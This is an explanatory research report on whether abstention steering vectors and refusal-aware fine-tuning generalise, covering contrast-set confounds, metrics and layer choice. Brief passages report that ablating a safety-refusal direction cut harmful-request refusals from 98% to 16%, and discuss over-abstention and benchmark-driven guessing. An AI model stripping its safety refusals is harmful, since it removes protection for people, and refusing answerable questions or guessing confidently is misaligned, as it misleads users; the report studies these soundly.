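# How well abstention steering vectors generalize to new domains, compared with abstention fine-tuning

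## Two ways to make a model say "I don't know", and what counts as a new domain

Large language models often answer questions whose answers they do not know, and the fluent, specific, wrong replies that result are called hallucinations. Here, abstention means that a model declines to answer because it does not know or because the question has no answer. This differs from safety refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request that it could have carried out. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for both.

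Activation steering and refusal-aware fine-tuning are two ways to make an existing model abstain more often. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs, and fine-tuning retrains its weights on examples of when to answer and when to decline. Researchers usually build both from a narrow set of questions, often trivia, so the practical issue is whether the model still declines the right questions when the subject, the format or the reason for not knowing changes.

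Two questions from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) will serve as a running example: "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" LeBron James is a famous basketball player, and Wilson Brown is made up. A model that abstains well gives a birth date for James and declines to give one for Brown.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays and other arbitrary facts don't. The paper derives a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues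 also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Its three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Later training could in principle remove the habit, but the usual grading rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a one in ten chance of getting a date right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The same guess then scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and guessing is better than abstaining only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

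*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists other explanations for hallucination, including training on human ratings, since raters prefer replies that agree with them. It also cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. The proof doesn't rule out avoiding false statements by abstaining. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, though it would be useless.

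Both techniques are plausible because there is evidence that models' internal states already contain some information about what the models don't know. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models that respond almost only to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond almost only to names it cannot. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, yet the models fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Both techniques therefore have to connect an existing signal to the words "I don't know".

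### What goes in and what comes out

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Every layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds to its values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each list. By the middle layers of a model like Gemma 2, the numbers at the end of "Wilson Brown" differ in a consistent way from those at the end of "LeBron James".

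To make a steering vector, one feeds in two groups of questions, one that calls for abstention and one that does not; together they form the contrast set. Out comes a single vector as long as the residual stream. At run time the method replaces the activation x at some layer with

x′ = x + m · r

where r is the vector and m the steering strength. A positive m pushes towards abstention and a negative m away from it. The weights stay as they were, so an operator can change m or switch the whole thing off. Itai and colleagues needed only 64 pairs of questions per vector. The danger is bluntness. Ferrando and colleagues, who found their vector by a different route, got Gemma 2 2B to decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, but the same vector also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Some methods therefore add a gate, a test on the input that decides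 whether to steer at all.

Refusal-aware fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with the desired replies, which are the correct answer where the model knows it and "I don't know" or an expression of doubt where it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's replies resemble these examples, and the tuned model then runs without an added vector. Wen and colleagues report disagreement about how well the learned behavior generalizes. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced a version called R-Tuning, argue that declining is a skill independent of the task, while Feng and colleagues found that such tuning does not generalize well across domains and models. Wen and colleagues also cite studies in which the tuned models wrongly refused more often.

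The two techniques can be combined. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) train one layer of a model to reproduce the effect of steering, so the model doesn't need steering afterwards.

### Counting right and wrong abstentions

Whether a question is "known" depends on the model. Yang and colleagues sample ten answers to each question and call it known if at least seven are right, unknown if at least seven are wrong. They drop the ones in between. Suppose a model then faces 100 questions of each kind, with these (invented) results:

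| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 known questions | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 unknown questions | 4 | 36 | 60 |

The abstention rate is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The over-abstention rate is the share of known or answerable questions on which it abstains, here 10%. The hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that it answers wrongly, here 36%. The abstention and hallucination rates add up to 96% because the model answered the other four questions correctly by luck.

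The over-abstention rate is the one to watch. Say a stronger vector lifts the abstention rate to 90% and cuts hallucinations to 9%. That sounds like a triumph until one learns that the model now also declines 55 of the 100 questions it could have answered. It refuses more, and it separates James from Brown less well than the headline suggests. (Coverage, the share of all questions answered, and risk, the error rate among those answered, put this trade-off on one scale.)

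Papers name and define these quantities inconsistently. Itai and colleagues define abstention and over-abstention rates as above. Wen and colleagues compute an "abstention rate" over all questions, which for the table gives 70 of 200, or 35%. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports "abstention recall", which is the same as Itai and colleagues' abstention rate. *Know2Guess* (2026) reports useful and needless abstentions separately, and doesn't count policy refusals as either.

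Studies also differ in what they count as abstaining. Ferrando and colleagues search replies for stock refusal phrases. Kirichenko and colleagues use a second language model as judge, and also count caveats and requests for clarification as abstention. Their judge was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so with a judge like this, a difference of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that they really differ.

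### How often current models guess

The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark, as first published, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, so the results describe models already prompted to abstain.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and, for two Google models, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, but it also guesses more. It gives wrong answers on about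 5% of all questions, compared with about 2% for Argon.

Artificial Analysis calculates these percentages differently from the hallucination rates in the table above. It does not sort questions into known and unknown beforehand. According to its current page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it divides wrong answers by all replies that were not correct, so a needless abstention increases the denominator. The model in the table would score 41 out of 111, or 37%. If it also declined 40 questions that it used to answer correctly, its score would improve to 27%. A model that declined everything would score zero. It is therefore not very surprising that the small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest score, 8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%.

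*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the tradeoff between hallucinating and abstaining too much. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each describe 38.8% of its subjects correctly, but Llama abstains more and hallucinates on 30%, compared with 59% for Gemma. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both older models now, each declined about half the questions. The paper treats this as over-abstention, but the abstention rate alone doesn't show how many of those questions the models could have answered.

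### Four ways a domain can be new

Five datasets recur in this literature:

- TriviaQA holds general trivia questions with short answers, in one part tied to Wikipedia and another tied to other web pages.
- PopQA asks about little-known people, places and works.
- EntityQA, which Ferrando and colleagues built from the public database Wikidata, covers basketball players, films, cities and songs.
- SelfAware collects unanswerable questions of several categories.
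- AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions.

The mildest change is a new source or subject. Yang and colleagues train on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA and test on the web part. In a harder test, they move from TriviaQA to EntityQA, which means from general trivia to facts such as the birth dates of basketball players. These two datasets are still similar, since both are in English, both require a short free answer, and in both the model typically lacks a fact that somebody has written down. Many evaluations involve even less change. Itai and colleagues test their vectors on question pairs made by the same procedure as the pairs used to build the vectors, and say that use outside that distribution is untested.

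A new question format can disrupt a method even when the facts stay the same. If a test offers four birth years for Wilson Brown, "I don't know" is no longer an expected reply unless the test adds such an option. Wen and colleagues cite work in which adding "None of the above" helped. The format can also change where the method reads the model's activations. Yang and colleagues take them at the last token of the question, which in a multiple-choice prompt may come after a list of options. The labels for which questions the model knows can also be wrong. If a model has no information about a set of four-option questions but picks the same letter in every attempt at a question, it will still get about a quarter of them right, and a test that samples ten answers per question would label those as known.

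Domains can also differ in why the model doesn't know the answer, though Kirichenko and colleagues observe that most abstention datasets hold this reason fixed. The birth date of a forgotten minor-league player is an obscure fact, while Wilson Brown is an invented entity. Asking in which year LeBron James won Wimbledon rests on a false premise. Asking how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight, lacks context. The Wimbledon and prednisone questions contain only familiar names, so a method that has only learned to react to unfamiliar names has nothing to react to. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish six such scenarios, including subjective questions and questions whose answer has changed since training. Across their datasets, abstention recall ranged from near-perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to near zero on MediQ, a medical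 set. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the recall levels are dated, but the spread shows that good abstention in one scenario is weak evidence of good abstention in another.

The last kind of shift is a change in language or response mode. The Wilson Brown question is just as unanswerable in Japanese, but Itai and colleagues worked only in English and leave other languages as an open question. Response mode mainly means whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for reasoning with their ordinary counterparts and found abstention 24% lower on average. The reasoning often included doubts but ended in a definite answer. Itai and colleagues switched written reasoning on and off in Qwen3-4B and found that steering had nearly the same pattern of effects in both modes, with a correlation of 0.94 for abstention rates.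 These findings are compatible because Qwen3-4B keeps the same weights in both modes, whereas training for reasoning changes them. A vector made for one model may therefore still work when written reasoning is switched on or off, but fail after the model is trained further.

Several of these shifts tend to occur together. MediQ differs from TriviaQA in both the subject and the reason for abstaining, so if a method built on TriviaQA fails on MediQ, the failure alone does not show which change caused it.

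## How the contrast set decides what the vector carries

Most abstention vectors are the model's average activation on questions that call for abstention minus its average activation on questions that don't. If the two groups also differ in topic, wording or length, the vector includes those differences along with any signal of ignorance, and steering applies them to every question the model receives. Researchers therefore need to check how else the two groups of trivia questions differed before asking whether a vector built on them will work on medical questions.

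### From sampled answers to a vector

The standard construction, called difference-in-means, has five steps:

1. Ask the model each question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and check the answers.
2. Label the question known or unknown by how many of the answers are right, and drop the questions in between.
3. Feed in each remaining question once more and record the residual stream at its last token, at one layer (usually near the middle of the model). By then the model has read the whole question but hasn't started to answer.
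4. Average the recorded activations within each group, number by number.
5. Subtract the known average from the unknown average.

In symbols,

r = mean of x(q) over U − mean of x(q) over K

where x(q) is the activation on question q, U is the set of unknown questions and K the set of known ones. Many researchers then divide r by its length, so that the steering strength m alone sets how far the activations move.

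Repeated sampling keeps lucky guesses out of the known group, but it doesn't separate facts the model lacks from facts it misremembers. A question about a birthday gets the label "unknown" whether the model gives the same wrong date ten times or ten different dates, although its internal states may differ a lot between the two cases.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. The first is 1 when the model has the answer and 3 when it doesn't. The second is 1 for questions about cities and 5 for questions about basketball players. (Real models have thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.) The LeBron James question is at (1, 5) and the Wilson Brown question is at (3, 5).

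This model happens to know more about cities. Of its ten known questions, eight are about cities and two about players. Of its ten unknown questions, two are about cities and eight about players. The averages are

known: (1, (8 × 1 + 2 × 5)/10) = (1, 1.8)

unknown: (3, (2 × 1 + 8 × 5)/10) = (3, 4.2)

and so r = (2, 2.4). The 2 is ignorance and the 2.4 is basketball. The basketball part equals the difference in the share of player questions (80% − 20%) times the gap between the topics (4). With equal shares it would vanish, leaving r = (2, 0).

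The contamination weakens steering. Divided by its length, r is about (0.64, 0.77), so a steering strength of 2 adds only 1.28 to the ignorance number, and the rest of the push makes a question about Paris look more like a question about basketball. The contamination also makes the vector a poor detector of ignorance. To measure how far a question lies along r, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The James question scores 0.64 × 1 + 0.77 × 5 = 4.49, while a question about an invented city, at (3, 1), scores only 2.69, so this measure wrongly rates the model as more ignorant about LeBron James than about the invented city.

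Labels based on sampling are prone to this kind of imbalance because a model's accuracy varies by topic. If it is weak on basketball, basketball questions will be overrepresented in the unknown group. The simplest remedy is to take equal numbers of known and unknown questions from each topic, though this only balances differences that researchers have thought to control for.

Even the clean vector (2, 0) can make the model decline questions it should answer if too much of it is added. Suppose the model declines whenever the first number exceeds 4, and answers both questions when unsteered. Adding (2, 0) moves James to 3 and Brown to 5, so the model correctly declines only the Brown question. Adding (4, 0) moves them to 5 and 7, so it declines both. The gap between the two questions stays at 2, so steering works like lowering the threshold. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*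 (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. Steering along geometrically different refusal directions had similar effects, and at higher strengths the models refused more prompts of every kind, including benign ones. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing context.

### Confounds in real contrast sets

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested the effect of a deliberate topic imbalance. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's text towards a given concept, and built vectors from each of two equally large sets of examples. One set had the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single topic group. With the imbalanced set, the steering score for a simple averaging method fell from 0.565 to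 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The cosine similarity between its vector and the topic direction reached 0.849 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so the vector mostly carried the topic instead of the intended concept.

Deleting the topic direction by hand brought the score back to 0.583. Xenos and colleagues also propose an automatic filter that needs no topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do, and it reached 0.543. None of these experiments involved abstention, and a 90% skew is extreme, so the 46% drop is not an estimate for a typical "I don't know" vector. The drop does show that the problem in the two-number example occurs in models with billions of parameters.

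Besides topic, a vector can pick up a preference for one answer label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies vectors built from a model's successes and failures at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the failures cluster in one answer class, the vector carries a label preference instead of anything about reasoning. Replacing the averages with principal component analysis, another common way to extract a direction, didn't help. The same thing could easily happen to an abstention vector. If a model answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question about drug safety, all questions whose true answer is "yes" count as known and all the others as unknown, so the vector carries the difference between "no" and "yes".

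The contrast set also determines which kind of not-knowing the vector represents. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sorts questions into answerable ones the model gets right, answerable ones it gets wrong, and unanswerable ones. The model's confidence in its answer separates the first group from the other two, while a score read from its hidden state separates the unanswerable questions from the rest. In four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hidden state predicted answerability almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1. It was much worse at predicting whether the model would answer an answerable question correctly, with scores of 0.64 and 0.59 in the two smaller models and 0.80 and 0.88 in the two larger ones.

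A vector built by contrasting unanswerable questions with answerable ones draws on a strong signal, but it may help little when a question has an answer the model doesn't know, such as the birth date of an obscure minor-league player. A vector built by contrasting wrong answers with right ones targets that case, but its signal is weaker, at least in small models.

### A direction for unfamiliar names

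The idea that models decline to answer when they don't recognize a name goes back to Ferrando and colleagues, who found their vector with sparse autoencoders rather than by subtracting averages. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is active on only some tokens. Ferrando and colleagues searched for latents that are active on unknown names and inactive on known ones, or the reverse.

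Their dataset, EntityQA, contains 7,487 players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They asked each model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director, and labeled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Because the label applies to the entity rather than to each question, LeBron James may count as known even if the model can't name the hospital where he was born.

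Ferrando and colleagues guarded against choosing latents that only respond to topic. For each latent, they subtracted the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did, separately for players, films, cities and songs. They then ranked the latents by their worst score across the four types. A latent that responded only to basketball would have scored near zero on cities and ranked low. The best latents were in the middle layers and distinguished unknown from known names in all four types.

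They also checked 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The latent for unknown names was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The latent for known names was active on 6%, 22% and 13.4%, respectively. The unknown latent was clearly active more often, as it should be, but it missed nearly half of the new songs in the Gemma models. Some of the titles may resemble older text, in which case these figures overstate the latent's errors.

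Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat model by adding latents found in the base model, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. Each added vector was about twice as long as the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown latent made the model refuse almost every time, for all four types of name, while the known latent slightly reduced refusals. When the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown latent's direction, refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the unmodified model uses this direction when it declines. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known latent didn't reduce refusals.

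The steered replies aren't always clean abstentions either. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gives Berlin as the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst. At a steering strength of 400, it replies that it can't find any information about him. At 500, still within the range Ferrando and colleagues chose, it describes him as a professional soccer player, although the players in the dataset are basketball players.

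The vector also makes the model decline on famous names, perhaps partly because it interferes with recall as well as prompting an "I don't know". Certain attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) normally copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown latent reduces these heads' attention to the name, even when the name is famous. The evidence for this is weak in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only 1 of 10 comparisons, compared with 9 of 10 in the 2B model.

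Ferrando and colleagues also found a different direction by using a different contrast. Excluding refusals, they compared questions a chat model answered correctly with those it got wrong, and read the activations at the end of the prompt instead of at the name. The best latent was active on ordinary text about things not yet known or disclosed, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. Given one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the latent's activation ranked them in the right order about 73% of the time. This direction depends less on names, so it might be a better starting point for questions that have familiar names but no answer, but they didn't steer with it.

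### Pairs that differ in one slot

Itai and colleagues control for confounds by writing each pair of questions from one template and changing only the part that makes abstention appropriate, rather than relying on other differences between two groups of questions to average out. They do this for three causes of abstention, including harmful requests (safety refusal in this report's terms). For comparison, they also build vectors from questions that share no template.

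| Cause | Should decline | Should answer | Source of the unmatched comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did the film Casino Royale come out? | When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out? | Ambiguous and clear questions, both from the dataset AmbigQA |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie? | Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice? | Questions about a fictional world; real search questions |
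| Harmful request | How to pick a lock on a front door | How to draft a weekly meal plan | A set of harmful instructions; a set of everyday instructions |

The unmatched knowledge vector shows how a vector can carry differences unrelated to knowledge. One group of questions is about a fictional universe and the other consists of questions people typed into a search engine, so the groups differ in subject, style and probably length, as well as in whether the model knows the answers.

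A large model, Kimi-K3, wrote the matched pairs and checked them after they had gone through some rule-based filters. Itai and colleagues then tested all the vectors on another 128 matched pairs per cause. They sampled three replies to each question from Qwen3-4B, and a second model judged whether each reply was an abstention.

The experiments added and subtracted the vectors at every layer, with strengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Steering in the early layers often produced broken text, and at strength 32, more than 10% of the replies collapsed into repetition or similar failures in some settings. The analysis therefore concentrates on strength 16. The effects were largest in the middle layers. There, adding the matched vector raised the abstention rate on ambiguous questions and on questions about fictional entities. It couldn't raise the rate on harmful requests because the model already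 refused all of them. Subtracting the matched vector lowered the rate for all three causes. Random vectors of the same length had no systematic effect, so the results depend on the vector's direction and not just its length.

Adding the vectors also raised over-abstention for all three causes. Itai and colleagues describe the abstention as excessive at moderate strengths and above, whether or not the model reasoned in writing first. Given the two-number example, this is what we would expect from a fixed vector. It makes the model more reluctant on every question, so the model also abstains on questions it could have answered.

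The matched vectors had consistently larger effects than the unmatched ones, even for ambiguity, where both groups of the unmatched set came from the same dataset. This fits the example too, because all the vectors have the same length, so one with less irrelevant content has a larger relevant component. But the matched vectors changed over-abstention more as well as abstention, and an unmatched vector at a higher strength might reach the same trade-off between the two. The comparison therefore shows that matched pairs give a vector with stronger effects, but not that the vector is better at separating questions the model should abstain on from those it should answer.

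Testing on pairs made by the same procedure also favored the matched vectors. A vector that encoded the presence of an invented name where a real one would normally appear would do very well on such a test.

The checks on the knowledge pairs confirm that the invented entity is invented and that the two questions have the same structure. They don't confirm that Qwen3-4B can answer the real question, which is the "should answer" half of the pair, and a model of that size will be unable to answer many of them. Some abstentions counted as over-abstention may therefore be sensible, and the average for "known" questions includes some that the model can't answer. Labeling the questions by sampling the model's answers would have identified these cases. Ideally, one would match the pairs on wording, then keep only those where the model demonstrably can answer one question but not the other.

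### Ignorance, ambiguity and harm share part of a direction

In Itai and colleagues' experiments, a vector built for one cause of abstention often affected the others. Steering with the missing-knowledge or harm vector changed the model's behavior for both other causes. The ambiguity vector changed abstention only on fictional entities. In one example, Qwen3-4B at first didn't recognize Susie Trenton, a made-up film character. After the researchers subtracted the harm vector, it named a made-up actress as having played her.

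The geometry of the vectors is loosely consistent with this. At the most effective layers, the cosine similarity was 0.163 between the vectors for ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.190 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm. These values are low, but random directions in this model typically have cosine similarities within about 0.02 of zero.

Other researchers disagree about how much the directions for ignorance and harm overlap. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models, at the layer where it was highest. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found an average of 0.049 across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a maximum of 0.183. When Aaliyan removed the safety direction from the model, refusals of harmful requests fell from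 98% to 16%, while abstention on questions the model couldn't answer changed little (82% before, 88% after).

The contrast sets probably explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues wrote 213 groups of four questions on a shared topic and template. Each group has one question that the model can't answer, one that it shouldn't answer, and a harmless, answerable version of each. The two problem questions can be almost the same request, such as asking for the phone number of a fictional person and asking for that of a real one. Several of the topics, such as access to personal data and abuse of computer systems, are also close to safety topics. Son and colleagues kept only the groups in which all six models declined both problem questions and answered both controls, so both vectors include the model's decision to refuse. That shared decision can't explain all of the disagreement, since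 Aaliyan's model also declined most of the questions in both categories.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, show that two directions can look related because of shared formatting, which is a reason to distrust high similarities in general. They compared the safety direction with a direction for impossible math and code questions in 11 models. On the full activations, the similarity averaged 0.240 and reached 0.781 in one case. About 81% of the similarity came from dimensions along which ordinary answerable questions also vary, such as topic, format and sentence structure. Removing those dimensions lowered the average to 0.097.

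This overlap matters when steering a model towards "I don't know". When Son and colleagues added either of their directions on harmless, answerable prompts, refusals generally rose, strongly in a tuned Llama model and less so in a tuned Gemma model. They also trained simple classifiers on the activations. One trained to spot unsafe questions recognized unanswerable ones with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on unanswerable questions recognized unsafe ones only 58 to 63% of the time. An abstention vector built from a contrast set full of sensitive topics could therefore carry much general refusal, and it might seem to transfer widely because it raises refusals in general rather than because abstention itself transfers.

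### Whether one direction is enough

All of this assumes that a single vector can control the behavior. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, using refusals unrelated to safety. They instructed a model either to refuse or to comply with 200 harmless queries, and extracted sets of one, two, three or five directions from the differences between the two conditions. They then checked whether adding the directions produced refusals and removing them stopped refusals, while keeping the text coherent.

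Even five directions didn't give reliable control. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effect of adding directions largely levelled off after three, and removing them didn't stop refusals in any of the four test settings. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removing them changed the model's behavior but made its text substantially less coherent.

These experiments are weaker evidence against abstention vectors than they may seem. The model declined because it was instructed to, even on topics it could explain, such as nuclear fission. The contrast also included the text of the replies, so the directions may capture how refusals are worded more than what causes them. The clearest failure was in removing refusals from Llama, whereas abstention steering mostly needs to add them. The experiments are still relevant to abstention because they show that a vector can be good at inducing a behavior without capturing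 everything that produces it. If a model declines on invented names, false premises and missing context for partly separate reasons, a vector built from invented names may only work on invented names.

### When the signal is there and the model answers anyway

Even a sound contrast set can yield the wrong vector, because a model may represent that a question has no answer without acting on it. A 2026 forum post about Llama 3.1 8B describes a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads activations, trained on the SelfAware questions. At layer 15, the probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and on 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions had almost no connection to answerability, although it may not have known the answers to some of the answerable questions it declined.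 On average, the unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further to the "unanswerable" side than those it declined.

The analysis covers one model and is correlational, since the author never steered the model. A small language model judged the replies, and the author checked 15 of them by hand. The 97.4% may also overstate the probe's performance, because the contrast set is again unmatched. SelfAware takes its answerable questions from existing quiz datasets and its unanswerable ones from elsewhere, including many that are subjective or hypothetical, so a classifier could tell many of them apart by style alone.

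Du and Hu found the same gap with better controls. Their impossible questions break a formal rule, as when one asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and their answerable questions come from the same categories. In models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, an impossible question scored higher than an answerable one along a single direction about 94% of the time, yet the models often gave impossible questions an answer such as 0.

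Du and Hu also changed the models' behavior by steering along this direction. In the settings that worked best, the share of replies that switched between answering and pointing out the problem was 33 to 52 percentage points higher than with random directions. On code questions, 2.1% of Mistral-7B's answers switched to flagging a problem at the lowest steering strength and 35.4% at the highest. So the signal can cause abstention if the steering is strong enough. Steering worked less well on another kind of unanswerable question, in which a passage didn't contain the requested fact. Mistral-7B's apparent gain of 34 points there shrank to 4 once Du and Hu excluded garbled replies.

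In medicine, a readable signal has been less useful for steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) covers directions for different types of failure on medical questions. On average, 88% of each direction coincided with a general "incorrect versus correct" direction, and steering with that shared part lowered performance by 12.1 points. Steering with the directions that a classifier used to tell failures apart did not reliably change behavior.

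One option is to build the contrast from behavior, comparing unanswerable questions on which the model flagged the problem with unanswerable questions it answered anyway. Du and Hu tried this for the math and code questions. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.40 with the one for recognizing impossibility, so the two overlap only partly. Among 50 impossible questions in each setting, they found essentially no outright refusals, so they had to count any reply that acknowledged the problem. Models that hardly ever decline need steering most, but they produce very few examples for building this kind of vector.

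## Choosing the layer, the strength and when to steer

To use a steering vector, researchers must choose which layer to add it to, how strongly to apply it, and which questions to use it on. Theory gives limited guidance. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the choice of strength largely heuristic, and in practice researchers try many settings and keep the best one. They then use that setting in every new domain, where it can be wrong even if the vector would work with a different one.

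### The sweep

Researchers first set aside a validation set of questions that they don't use to build the vector or run the final test. They steer the model on these questions at each candidate layer and strength, score the replies, and use the best-scoring combination in all later experiments.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 datasets, mostly about a model's stated personality and attitudes. They split each dataset into 40% for building a vector, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. The best layer was nearly the same for many datasets, so they used layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat for every dataset. The layer, at least, may carry over fairly well from one dataset to another.

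Layers and strengths for abstention steering have to be scored on both known and unknown questions, because choosing them by hallucination rate alone would favor a setting at which the model declines everything. Yang and colleagues measure the hallucination rate on unknown questions and accuracy on known ones, and look for a layer that lowers hallucination while keeping accuracy high. They don't give a formula for weighing the two. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, they chose layer 16 and a strength of 4 for the steering effect that they then train into the weights.

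Strengths from different papers aren't comparable. Yang and colleagues use the raw difference between the two averages, so a strength of 4 moves an activation by four times that difference. Itai and colleagues scale their vectors to a fixed length, so the same strength moves an activation by a different amount.

The layer and the strength also have to be chosen together, because activations differ in size between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a model with 2 billion parameters, activations are about 75 units long at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The experiment scaled its pushes to this length, so each strength on its list pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. In the late layers of a model with 9 billion parameters, by contrast, most of the directions needed a strength larger than any on the list. A sweep that tried only one strength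 per layer could therefore reject a good layer.

To shorten the search, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* suggests first finding the largest strength at which the model's output still depends on the prompt and doesn't collapse onto a few tokens, and then searching only below that strength.

### From no effect to broken text

In the two-number example from the previous section, the model declines once the ignorance number exceeds 4. With a push of 1 or less, it still answers both questions. A push of more than 1 and up to 3 makes it decline only the Wilson Brown question, and a push above 3 makes it decline the LeBron James question too.

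In real models, even stronger steering can make the replies incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B with vectors for harmful behavior and tested it on 313 prompts. All 313 replies passed a coherence check at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. The experiment steered 16 layers at once, which may have made the replies incoherent at lower strengths than steering one layer would. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strength at which an abstention vector would have the same effect.

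Broken text also distorts abstention scores, and the direction of the error depends on the metric. Yang and colleagues count every reply to an unknown question as a hallucination unless it contains one of a list of stock phrases, such as "cannot confirm", so nonsense would count as a hallucination. If a study counted only definite wrong answers as hallucinations, the same nonsense would look like an improvement. In Du and Hu's result for Mistral-7B, garbled replies accounted for most of the apparent gain.

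### Plain steering at every layer

Yang and colleagues report the most direct test of how the layer affects abstention. In an appendix, they compare their training method, CASAL, with contrastive activation addition, layer by layer. Contrastive activation addition is the standard technique of adding a difference-in-means vector while the model runs.

Plain steering lowered the hallucination rate on unknown questions at most layers, and layers 10 to 20 worked best. But by layer 30, steering had cut accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10%.

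It is unclear what replaced the correct answers, because the appendix contradicts itself. Its text says that refusals on known questions rose significantly in the later layers, but the figure's caption says they stayed low, at about 10 to 15% across layers. If the text is right, the model was mostly over-abstaining, which a lower strength or a gate might fix. If the caption is right, most of the lost answers turned into wrong answers or broken text, which would mean that steering damaged the model's recall or its language. Damaged recall suggests steering at another layer.

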